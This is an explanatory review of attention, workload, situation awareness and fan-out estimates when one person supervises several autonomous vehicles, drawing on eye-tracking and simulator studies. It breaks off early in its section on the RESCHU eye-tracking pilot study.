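# Attention and workload when one person supervises several autonomous vehicles

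## What the operator does, and how attention and workload are measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and steps in while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot is on, as do staff in power-plant control rooms. As vehicles have become able to steer themselves, this work has spread to drones, ships, mobile robots and driverless cars, often with one person responsible for several at once. That person may be called a pilot, dispatcher or remote assistant, but the general term is operator. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how many vehicles an operator can supervise and how to tell when that number is too high.

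An operator might be supervising eight unmanned aircraft, shown on a map as symbols moving slowly towards diamonds that mark places to search. Yellow circles mark hazard areas, which appear and disappear unpredictably and damage any aircraft that flies through them. Seven of the aircraft need no input, but the eighth has just reached its diamond, and an "engage" button becomes active. The operator clicks it, and a camera image opens with a line of text describing the target. The operator pans and zooms to find the target and right-clicks on it, and the aircraft sets off for its next task. Meanwhile, a new hazard area may have appeared in front of one of the other seven.

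The scene comes from RESCHU, a research simulator that Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015) used in a small eye-movement study, *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*. In their version, the operator avoided hazards by choosing a low, medium or high tolerance for damage, and the software worked out new routes. The operator could not steer individual aircraft. The paper calls this task-based control, as opposed to vehicle-based control, where the operator can redirect each aircraft.

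### Driving, watching and answering calls

Supervising a vehicle can mean several jobs that take very different amounts of a person's time. In direct control, the operator steers and brakes remotely, in practice one vehicle at a time. In continuous monitoring, the vehicles drive themselves and the operator watches for signs of trouble. An operator who answers requests for help can leave a vehicle alone until it reports that it is stuck. For road vehicles, the *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the terms remote driving, remote monitoring and remote assistance.

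It is not always obvious whether a remote operator is driving or assisting. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by where the operator's input goes in the vehicle's software. The operator is driving if the input goes straight to the steering, throttle or brakes, and assisting if it helps the software interpret the scene or plan a path while the vehicle still drives itself. Their example is a car that stops at a dark patch on the road because it cannot tell whether the patch is a shadow or an obstacle. The operator might turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go round it. As long as the software treats that movement as a hint about the object, the operator is assisting, even though they are using a steering wheel.

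Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate job, because people can only watch effectively when they know what they are watching for. They also identify a case where an operator has to keep watching after answering a call. A driving system avoids collisions by itself within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. If the operator tells the car to proceed through a space where its software had detected an object, however, the car may not avoid something it otherwise would have, so the operator has to watch until it is through. Any other vehicle that needs help has to wait during that time, even though the original request seemed to need only one click.

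An operator's job may also change without anyone deciding that it should. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality display that lets one person leave simulated drones to inspect a building by themselves, edit a drone's route, or fly one by hand while the rest carry on. Six experienced drone pilots tried it with up to 15 drones. With five to ten, they could keep track of the fleet and still control individual drones. With more, they moved towards what the paper calls exception-based monitoring, reacting to problems as they came up. Six people are too few to establish how many drones it takes to cause this change. Still, "one person supervises 15 drones" could describe either way of working, and what the operator knows about the fleet differs greatly between the two.

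Employers have good reasons to want one person to supervise several vehicles. Some current systems need more people than vehicles. The MQ-9 Reaper, a military drone, needs a pilot and a second operator for its payload. In *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, Wong and Seet (2017) list the benefits of having one person supervise several robots, which include lower labour costs, better use of scarce staff and fewer people in dangerous places. After the attacks of September 2001, fire chiefs at the World Trade Center site wanted as few people as possible on the rubble, including robot operators. A driverless taxi service that needs one remote worker for each car still has to pay as many people as it would with drivers, so it starts to save on labour only when each worker can supervise a second car. But Wong and Seet point out that operators have to divide their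 limited attention among all the robots. Each time they switch to another robot, they have to work out again what it is doing.

### Attention, workload and situation awareness

Attention is the mind's selection of some things to process at the expense of others. Workload is how much of a person's limited mental and physical capacity a task takes up. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of mental workload, according to Wong and Seet, but the proposed definitions all assume that the capacity is finite.

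The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator may notice that a drone's battery indicator has changed colour (perception), realise that the drone cannot finish its side of the building (comprehension), and foresee that it will fly home in two minutes and leave a gap in the inspection (projection). An operator can also notice a change without understanding what it means. Someone supervising several vehicles has to keep track of the mission as a whole as well as the position, activity and condition of each vehicle.

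Lightly loaded operators often have worse awareness than busier ones, even though they have capacity to spare. People who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them over time, which is called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and undemanding tasks are more prone to it. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the same people when they performed a complex computer task themselves and when they only monitored automation. Their awareness scores were about half as high when they monitored.

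Human-factors researchers call the broader difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that automation fails so rarely that the operator becomes a passive onlooker, who then struggles to find the cause and choose a response when it does fail. Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, had earlier written that automation leaves the operator two general kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over". Hours of monitoring prepare an operator poorly for taking over.

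Too much work also harms awareness, though not in everybody. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. They measured workload with participants' own ratings and with a secondary task, a small extra job that people tend to neglect when the main one fills their capacity. On average, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but half the participants showed a link between awareness and only one of the two workload measures, and 30% showed no link with either. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular operator, and researchers interested in both awareness and workload have to measure both.

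### From gaze samples to fixations

Eye tracking is the most direct way to record where an operator's visual attention goes. The tracker films the eyes and uses the pupil and the reflection of light from the cornea to calculate where on the screen the operator is looking. The output is a table of samples, each with a time, a horizontal and a vertical position, and usually a pupil diameter. Peters and colleagues recorded 60 samples a second, or 36,000 in a ten-minute mission.

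Nobody can do much with 36,000 dots. Fortunately the eye does not glide evenly across a screen. It rests for a moment, jumps, and rests again. A rest is a fixation, a short period in which the gaze stays on roughly one spot, often for 200 to 400 milliseconds. A jump is a saccade. People take in little or nothing during a saccade, so analysts usually keep the fixations and throw the saccades away. Salvucci and Goldberg (2000), in *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols*, set out the simplest procedure for telling them apart, which relies on a speed threshold:

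1. Calculate how fast the gaze moved between each sample and the next.
2. Label the sample "fixation" if the speed is below the threshold and "saccade" if it is not.
3. Merge consecutive fixation samples into one fixation and discard the saccade samples.
4. Store each fixation's average position, starting time and duration.

Analysts give gaze speed in degrees of visual angle per second so that it does not depend on the distance to the screen. Peters and colleagues used their tracker's default threshold of 30 degrees per second. At 60 samples a second, that allows half a degree of movement between samples, or about 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Saccades typically exceed 300 degrees per second, which would move the gaze about 5 centimetres in the same interval. With clean data, saccades are therefore well above the threshold.

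The speed method is less reliable on noisy data, especially from fast trackers. At 1,000 samples a second, a threshold of 30 degrees per second corresponds to about a third of a millimetre between samples, and measurement jitter alone can exceed that. Orioma, Krivan and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based methods*, tested the method on recordings of 15 people at that rate. On clean data, its labels matched the reference labels for 90 to 93% of samples. When they added heavy artificial noise without changing the threshold, the match fell below 20%.

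Even the good figure needs some care, because about 92% of the samples were fixations, and a program that labelled every sample "fixation" would have scored about 92%. The reference labels also came from the tracker's own software, which itself uses speed and acceleration thresholds, rather than from a human judge. Fixation counts from two studies with different trackers or settings therefore cannot be safely compared, and a count means little if the study does not report the quality of the recording.

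Moving vehicles also complicate eye tracking, because the eye follows a moving object smoothly, without jumping. Tobii, a maker of eye trackers, warns in its documentation that its speed-based filter does not distinguish this pursuit from a fixation. An operator who follows a slow symbol across the map may therefore appear in the data to be staring at a single spot.

Researchers then assign the fixations to areas of interest, which are marked regions of the display. On the RESCHU screen these would be the map, the camera image, the message window and the control panels. The basic measures are the number of fixations in each area, their average duration, and the share of total time the gaze spent there. These measures leave out when each fixation happened, which may be what matters. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) therefore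 adds two measures that account for timing, namely whether a person looked at an indicator after it changed and how long an area went without a look.

Gaze shifts between areas show how the operator scans. Suppose that 20 fixations on the map are followed by 12 on the map again, 6 on the camera image and 2 on the message window. The estimated probabilities for the next fixation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Researchers estimate these probabilities for every area and put them in a table called a transition matrix. The method treats the next fixation as dependent only on the current one, which is a simplification, because an operator who has just checked the messages probably remembers doing so.

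Pupil size is a rough sign of mental effort, because pupils widen when people think hard. They also widen in dim light and narrow in bright light, which makes pupil size harder to interpret when the contents of a screen keep changing. If a bright camera image opens just as a difficult search begins, the light counteracts the widening caused by effort.

None of these measures shows how the person interpreted what they looked at. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter and colleagues in which 20 airline pilots flew with the autopilot in a mode that would keep the aircraft from starting its descent. Four made sure the correct mode was set in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indicator showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

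Those nine may not have registered what they saw, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do, and gaze data cannot distinguish between the two. People's minds can also wander while their gaze stays fixed, and people who concentrate on one thing can overlook another in the same place. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video could miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. A missing fixation is stronger evidence, because a person who never looked at an indicator probably does not know what it showed, although people do notice movement and large changes in their peripheral vision.

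### Asking the operator

The System Usability Scale (SUS), published by John Brooke in 1996, is a ten-statement questionnaire that gives an interface a score from 0 to 100. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, reproduces the first statement in its entry *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently." The second is that the system is needlessly complex, and the rest continue to alternate between positive and negative. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer to the odd-numbered, positive statements and subtracts each answer to the even-numbered, negative statements from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and the scorer multiplies the sum by 2.5.

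For example, someone might answer 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 to the positive statements and 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 to the negative ones. The positive statements yield 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 points and the negative ones 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 15. Multiplying the total of 28 by 2.5 gives a score of 70, which is not a percentage. Peters and colleagues put the average for interfaces in general at about 67, so 70 is close to average. The score does not measure workload, and an operator can find a display pleasant and still miss things on it.

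Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task they have just done on six scales. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), mental, physical and temporal demand (time pressure) concern what the task imposes on the person, while effort, frustration and performance (the person's own opinion of how well it went) concern the person's interaction with the task.

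The full procedure has a second part, which many researchers skip. As Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) explain in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, the person sees each of the 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, so the weights add up to 15. The final score is the weighted average of the ratings. The version without weights, known as the raw TLX, is a plain average.

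The choice can matter a good deal. An invented operator might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65, and the raw score is 290 / 6, or about 48. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found a similar gap among the seven people who completed the longest version in their online survey, with averages of 65 and 52. Seven people are too few to establish how large the gap usually is, and the two versions agreed closely in some earlier studies. Even so, anyone comparing TLX scores from two experiments should first check which version each one used.

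NASA calls the index a subjective assessment tool, and the SUS is also subjective. Both record an impression, normally after the event. Two operators may rate an identical hour differently because one is more experienced or more reluctant to admit to a struggle. The answers are still useful because feeling overloaded is part of what researchers want to know about. A more serious limitation is that people cannot report events they did not notice, so an operator who missed a warning may remember an easy shift.

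### Testing what the operator knows and does

Situation-awareness probes avoid that problem by checking the operator's answers against the facts. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hides the display and asks questions such as where the third aircraft is, which vehicle has a fault and which will need help next. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) notes that such probes cover future states as well as current ones, and that the experimenter has to pause the task to use them. Pausing is possible in a simulator but not with real cars in traffic, which largely explains the interest in body sensors. In the study by Festa and colleagues, one measure derived from the brain's electrical activity predicted SAGAT scores, even after they allowed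 for workload and difficulty. A second technique, which used light to track blood oxygen in the brain, showed no relation to the scores.

Some researchers prefer to have people rate their own awareness afterwards. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) collects ratings of the demand on the person's attention, the attention they had available (supply), and their understanding of the situation. The standard score is understanding − (demand − supply), so a higher demand rating lowers the score even if the person knows just as much about what is going on.

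*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows both the usefulness and the problems of asking operators to rate their own awareness and workload. Eighteen volunteers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone for about ten seconds, until as many as three other vehicles converged on it. They got their information from screens, a vibrating vest, or both, then rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX. Awareness scores were lower and workload scores higher for the drone than for the car. Both vest conditions produced higher awareness scores than screens alone, with no increase in workload.

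Wang and colleagues also report that demand and workload rose together in every condition. This is partly to be expected, because earlier research they cite found that SART demand ratings and several NASA-TLX scales largely measure the same thing. They were right to look at the three components separately, which showed that understanding was also lower with the drone, although this was the volunteers' own rating of their understanding. In a direct comparison that Wang and colleagues also cite, SAGAT reflected what people knew, while SART was closer to how confident they felt.

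Performance measures don't rely on opinions. In RESCHU they include targets found, damage to the aircraft and the time from the click on "engage" to the answer. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard for judging awareness, since a person who acts correctly has presumably seen and understood the problem. Performance measures can still miss strain. Wong and Seet describe an experiment in which one person assigned several missiles to targets. Under time pressure the participants settled for inferior assignments but still met the mission's objectives, so a score based only on success would not have shown the decline.

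Mumaw and Billman advise combining the measures to find where things went wrong. If an aircraft flies into a new hazard, the gaze record can show whether the operator looked at that part of the map, a probe can test whether the operator knew about the hazard, and the log shows whether a new route followed. An operator who never looked may need a better alert. If the operator looked and knew about the hazard but did nothing, they may have misjudged the danger or been busy with another aircraft.

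## Calculating how many vehicles one person can handle

Fan-out is the estimated largest number of vehicles one operator can serve. The usual formula for it needs only two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to serve it once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While the first vehicle runs by itself, the operator can serve NT/IT others. Counting the first vehicle as well gives:

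fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone searches by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. After serving the first drone, the operator can serve four others for 30 seconds each before the first needs attention again, so fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. With a sixth drone, every drone would spend 30 seconds of each round waiting.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the same formula from the share of the operator's attention that each robot takes. Each drone in the example takes 30 seconds out of every 150, or a fifth of the operator's time, so five drones take all of it.

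Neglect time depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. In one of the 2005 experiments, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes while the experimenters kept giving them other tasks. After 30 seconds unattended, robots that followed a list of waypoints were working at about 40% of their capacity, while robots that took instructions one junction at a time had almost stopped making progress. A designer who accepts 40% can give the waypoint robots a neglect time of 30 seconds, but one who requires 60% has to use a shorter time and gets a lower fan-out from the same robots. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next place where it needs help, so fan-out goes up even though each robot gets less done.

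### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

In this calculation, every drone gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds per round, fan-out falls from 5 to 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything, or because the operator is still switching to it, working out what is going on and deciding what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count the time spent switching and deciding as part of interaction time, so wait time (WT) includes only queueing and unnoticed waits.

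Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, took part in the experiment that measured these waits. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions to destroy air defences. They completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant had one of four levels of software support. The lowest was a plain table of times, and the highest armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

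Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits during interactions and 35 seconds for queues. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, estimated fan-out fell by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others.

One level of support, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, unexpectedly made things worse. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. The large share of unnoticed waiting is better supported, because it did not differ significantly between versions.

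Cummings and Mitchell may also have counted some waits as unnoticed when the operator had seen the problem. They recorded an unnoticed wait when an aircraft had a problem and the operator, judging by mouse clicks and time stamps, was not engaged in any task. An operator who was silently thinking about the problem could look the same in such a record. Eye tracking could have separated at least some of these cases.

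Adding the two kinds of waiting together is also questionable. When a vehicle goes unnoticed while the operator does nothing, the operator's time is wasted, so counting it as lost capacity makes sense. A queued vehicle gets worse service, but the operator loses no time, because they are serving another vehicle, whose interaction time already includes that period. The revised formula may therefore underestimate how many vehicles one person can handle when most of the waiting is in queues.

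### Predicting a larger team from a smaller one

A formula like this would be most useful if it could predict, from a test with a few vehicles, how many more the operator could handle. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether that works. Twelve people sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. The operator chose a robot's destination and, when it arrived, had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying an object in a camera image. The robot then carried the object out. After eight minutes, a simulated explosion destroyed the maze and any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

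Each participant worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more objects from deep in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams did. Overall, operators did best with four to six robots.

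*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a follow-up experiment with 64 people that found the same range. Operators with eight robots could have left two outside and done as well as with six. But on average they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, then had to hurry robots out carrying nothing in the last minute. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) examines the choices of 16 operators, only three of whom held robots back. After only a few practice missions, operators cannot be relied on to recognise their own limit.

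The basic formula predicted this limit poorly. Its estimate of fan-out rose almost linearly with the size of the robot team that Crandall and Cummings had measured. The estimate fell within the observed range of four to six only when they used measurements from teams of six or eight, which required testing the larger teams first.

However, neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots had time to spare, so they kept adjusting routes, which cut short periods when the robots could have run alone. People with eight more often let each robot continue to its destination, which also tended to be farther away. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams. In this task, measuring two robots and applying the formula would therefore have underestimated how many an operator could handle.

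Adding waiting time made the estimates more consistent, but they were all too low. Crandall and Cummings did better with a simulation that used the full distribution of recorded behaviour, including how operators chose which robot to serve, instead of averages. Its predictions followed the general trend as teams grew, but became less accurate the further the team size was from the one measured, especially when the measurements came from two-robot teams.

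### Telling operators where to attend

As teams grew, operators also became worse at choosing which robot to serve. Crandall and colleagues tried to correct this in the 2011 study by using their simulation to search for the best order of priorities in each minute of an eight-robot mission. The simulation predicted that operators who followed those priorities would score almost three points more.

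Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the display. In the manual version they chose robots themselves, and in the guided version the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the automatic version they clicked "Next" and the software chose. The choices matched the recommendations about 50% of the time in the manual version, 60% in the guided version and over 95% in the automatic one.

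The predicted improvement did not appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic version, although the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. A test with twelve people cannot rule out a small benefit, but it should have shown some sign of a large one. Crandall and colleagues attribute part of the problem to interaction time, which was 1.6 seconds longer in the automatic version than in the manual one. People who had not chosen a robot themselves sometimes needed longer to work out its situation.

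The automatic version reduced participants' reported workload, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and many were frustrated that they could not pick a robot themselves. Eight preferred the guided version, and several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might have missed. The paper concludes that software should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. This fits the results, though the evidence for guidance comes more from participants' preferences than from their performance.

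### Utilisation and simultaneous requests

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time spent on required tasks. For N identical vehicles it is N × IT/(NT + IT), as long as the operator can keep up. Each drone in the first example adds 20%, so a fan-out of five means 100% utilisation, with no time to look around, rest or recover from a delay. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above 70%. To stay below that limit, an operator could supervise three drones (60%) but not four (80%).

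Vehicles can wait a long time for help even when the operator's utilisation is low. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of one person's time ten robot arms would need. The arms practise tasks such as putting a disk on a rod, then undo their work so that they can try again. When an arm fails to undo its work, a person has to put things back. One arm practising with a test tube needed 42 seconds of human time over 1,365 seconds of practice, so ten such arms would take 10 × 42/1,365, or 30.8%, of an operator's time. Ten arms on the disk task would take 8.5%, and the other two tasks fell in between.

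Nobody ran ten arms at once in that study. The estimate multiplies the figures for one arm by ten and adds no time for noticing an alert or switching between arms. Qiao and colleagues also point out that such averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long an arm might wait. If requests came at random in the test-tube task, the operator would already be busy with one of the other nine arms roughly a quarter of the time when an arm needed help. The delay matters little if an arm can stop and wait, but it would matter a great deal for an aircraft running low on fuel.

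An operator who is free for most of the shift can still respond too late, because requests can arrive together. With the same times as before, two drones take up 40% of the operator's time. If both request help at the same moment, the second waits 30 seconds while the operator helps the first. That is too long if the second drone needs a response within 20 seconds. A third request at the same moment would wait a minute.

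If every neglect time and interaction time were exactly the same, these two drones would not clash again. The first would need help 150 seconds after the original clash and the second after 180 seconds, just as the operator finished with the first. Five drones would likewise settle into a rota, and the operator could serve the full fan-out without any drone waiting.

### When the assumptions fail

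Actual interactions vary in length. If one of the five drones needs 90 seconds instead of 30, each of the other four has to wait an extra minute. Averages can also shift for trivial reasons. Between the two experiments in Crandall and colleagues' 2011 paper, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. The average search for a city dropped from 20 seconds to 15, which made their original predictions inaccurate.

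Interaction time may also grow with the fleet. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into choosing which robot to serve, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. With more robots, the operator has more to check before choosing one, and the robots' situations may be more varied. Interaction times stayed nearly constant in the 2007 maze study, but that does not contradict this point because the study counted the time spent choosing a robot separately.

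The formula also assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a storm or a lost radio link can give the whole fleet a problem at once. The average demand over a month might hardly change, yet the operator would have every vehicle waiting for help at the same time.

Dependence between vehicles can also help. In another of the 2005 experiments, 24 people each managed three robots, any of which could collect any goal. With the simpler controls in the more complex mazes, they often finished much sooner than the model predicted. They had spread the robots out and ignored any robot with no goal nearby, which the model did not account for.

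An operator who can command vehicles as a group may be able to handle even more of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a military robot swarm, points out that sending one command to several robots spreads the interaction time among them. If a 30-second command served ten of the drones in the example, the interaction time would be three seconds per drone and the calculated fan-out would be 41. But drones that start together may also need help at the same time, so the operator could not necessarily supervise 41.

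The original formula also works only if the operator notices every request immediately, and the aircraft experiment gives strong reason to doubt that. One response is to have someone else watch for problems. *HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which two people supervise 12 robots. One watches the robots on site and flags any that need help, which a predictive model can also do. The other responds to the alerts and takes control remotely. The second person no longer has to detect every problem alone, but the operation has to pay two people, and the ratio is six robots per person.

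### An upper limit and a design aid

Despite these criticisms, fan-out could be defended as a formula meant only to give an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell present their version this way, and say that it does not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control. An upper limit can still help planners identify unrealistic proposals. If the calculation gives five vehicles under ideal conditions, a plan for one person to supervise 12 similar vehicles would need strong justification.

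But in the maze experiment, the version with waiting time gave numbers below the four to six robots that people handled best, so it was not an upper limit there. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure neglect time. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a robot could run before it reached its goal or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot to cope. Neglect time measured the first way gives a generous limit based on what the robot can do. When researchers measure it from actual use, it also reflects the operator's habits, which change as the fleet grows. Anyone who quotes a fan-out figure as a limit should therefore say which kind of neglect time it uses.

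The same expression can also give a minimum fleet size. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes robot arms that handle parts of a task themselves and queue for a person to demonstrate the rest. The paper recommends a fleet of at least one plus the ratio of the person's working rate to each robot's. In the drone example, the operator can serve two drones a minute and each drone produces half a request a minute, so the result is again 2/0.5 + 1 = 5, but five is now the smallest fleet that keeps the person constantly busy. That is a sensible aim when a waiting robot causes little harm, but not when the waiting vehicle is a car stopped in traffic.

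The formula is probably most useful to designers for comparing possible improvements. In the version with waiting time, an alert that gets the operator's attention ten seconds sooner raises fan-out as much as controls that shorten each interaction by ten seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed waits were about three times as long as interactions, so helping operators notice problems could save more time than shortening interactions.

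## A pilot study with four people and two usable eye-tracking records

If operators lose more time to unnoticed problems than to slow controls, designers need to know where operators look while they work. Peters and colleagues studied this in RESCHU, the search simulator with the diamonds and hazard circles. They ran a pilot study, a small first study meant to try out methods and suggest hypotheses. Only two of the four participants produced complete gaze records, and Peters and colleagues claim no conclusive statistics. The study is mainly useful as a worked example, because it goes from raw gaze samples to proposals for a better display in few enough steps that a reader can check each one.

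### The display and the task

MIT developed RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles) to test tasks such as surveillance and identification, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Peters and colleagues cite Nehme's 2008 MIT thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, for a fuller description. Mary Cummings, who co-wrote several of the fan-out studies, supervised the thesis.

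The screen has six areas: a map, a search window that shows the camera image, a message window that displays the description of the target, and three control panels. The engage panel has the button that opens a camera image, the scheduling panel lists when each vehicle will reach its task, and the re-plan panel lets the operator choose how much damage to risk.

To avoid a hazard, the operator sets the damage tolerance and clicks "Re-plan Times". The software works out new arrival times for all the vehicles, and the operator accepts the plan by clicking a check mark in the scheduling panel. After each search, the software chooses the aircraft's next task and sends the aircraft there in a straight line.

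Peters and colleagues were responding largely to a 2014 experiment by Cummings, Bertuccelli and colleagues, which used RESCHU to compare task-based with vehicle-based control. Under vehicle-based control, operators assigned tasks to each aircraft themselves. Under task-based control, they made a list of tasks and the aircraft divided it among themselves. Operators performed better under task-based control, and their performance held up better as the workload increased. Experience with video games also helped, though a small amount was enough. The experimenters still wanted future systems to let operators take lower-level control when they needed it.

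In the fan-out formula, the interaction time for a single re-planning command is spread over four or eight vehicles, because the command serves the whole fleet. This doesn't reduce the work of searching, because someone still has to look through every camera image.

If task-based control works better, designers need a way to judge and improve the displays built for it. Two of the three people behind the pilot study, Surana and Bertuccelli, had also worked on the 2014 comparison. They could use questionnaires to learn whether people liked an interface, but not much about which part of it to change, and they hoped to find that out with eye tracking.

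### Four men and a questionnaire

All four participants were men who worked in science or engineering. Three were aged 18 to 34 and one was 35 to 44. Each went through a training module until he felt ready, had the contact-free eye tracker calibrated, and then ran one ten-minute mission. He tried to find as many targets as possible and to keep damage to the vehicles low. Afterwards he filled in a questionnaire.

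| Participant | Vehicles | Earlier experience with RESCHU | Usability score | Enjoyed using it | Complete gaze record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None | 21.4 | No | No |
| 2 | 8 | Some | 71.4 | No opinion | No |
| 3 | 4 | None | 32.1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | Extensive | 71.4 | Yes | Yes |

Of the four men, only the two who supervised eight vehicles had used RESCHU before. Their higher scores are therefore not evidence that a bigger fleet makes the interface easier to use. Peters and colleagues suspect that experience inflated those scores.

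The usability score is a shortened SUS. Peters and colleagues judged three of the ten statements irrelevant to RESCHU, which left three positive statements and four negative ones. Scored as in the full version, the three positive statements contribute the sum of their answers minus 3, and the four negative ones contribute 20 minus the sum of theirs. The total runs from 0 to 28, and multiplying it by 100/28, or 25/7, stretches it to the usual 100:

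modified score = 25/7 × (17 + sum of positive answers − sum of negative answers)

Someone who answered 4, 4 and 3 to the positive statements and 2 to each of the negative ones would score 25/7 × (17 + 11 − 8) = 25/7 × 20, or 71.4. Participants 2 and 4 got this score, though their individual answers may have been different.

The paper compares these scores with the average of about 67 for interfaces, but warns that the shortened questionnaire makes the comparison difficult. Each statement on the full SUS is worth up to 10 points, so the three missing statements could have added between 0 and 30 points. Participant 1's seven answers would have earned him 15 points, so his full score would have been between 15 and 45. For participant 3 the range is 22.5 to 52.5. Both men would have scored below 67 however they answered the missing statements. Participants 2 and 4 could have scored anywhere from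 50 to 80, so the paper's description of them as close to average is much less certain.

Peters and colleagues also asked how much each man had enjoyed using the system, and took the agreement between enjoyment and usability scores as a sign that the modified score was valid. This is weak support because each man gave both opinions in the same questionnaire, so a good or bad mood would have affected both. Participants 2 and 4 also had identical usability scores but differed on enjoyment.

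The specific complaints are more useful. All four men said the characters on the screen were too small. They also commonly wrote that the search window was too small and tedious to navigate, and that the map was too big.

The missing gaze data support the complaint about text. The experimenters saw participants 1 and 2 squint and lean in towards the screen, which kept the tracker from recording their eyes properly. Both said they were having trouble reading it, which was consistent with the questionnaire. The two usable records therefore come from the men who had less trouble seeing the display, and the gaze results leave out the participants whose eye movements might have revealed most about its faults.

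### Where the two men looked

Participant 3 was new to RESCHU and supervised four vehicles, while participant 4 was an expert and supervised eight. The labels "newcomer" and "expert" are easier to follow, but they leave out the difference in the number of vehicles.

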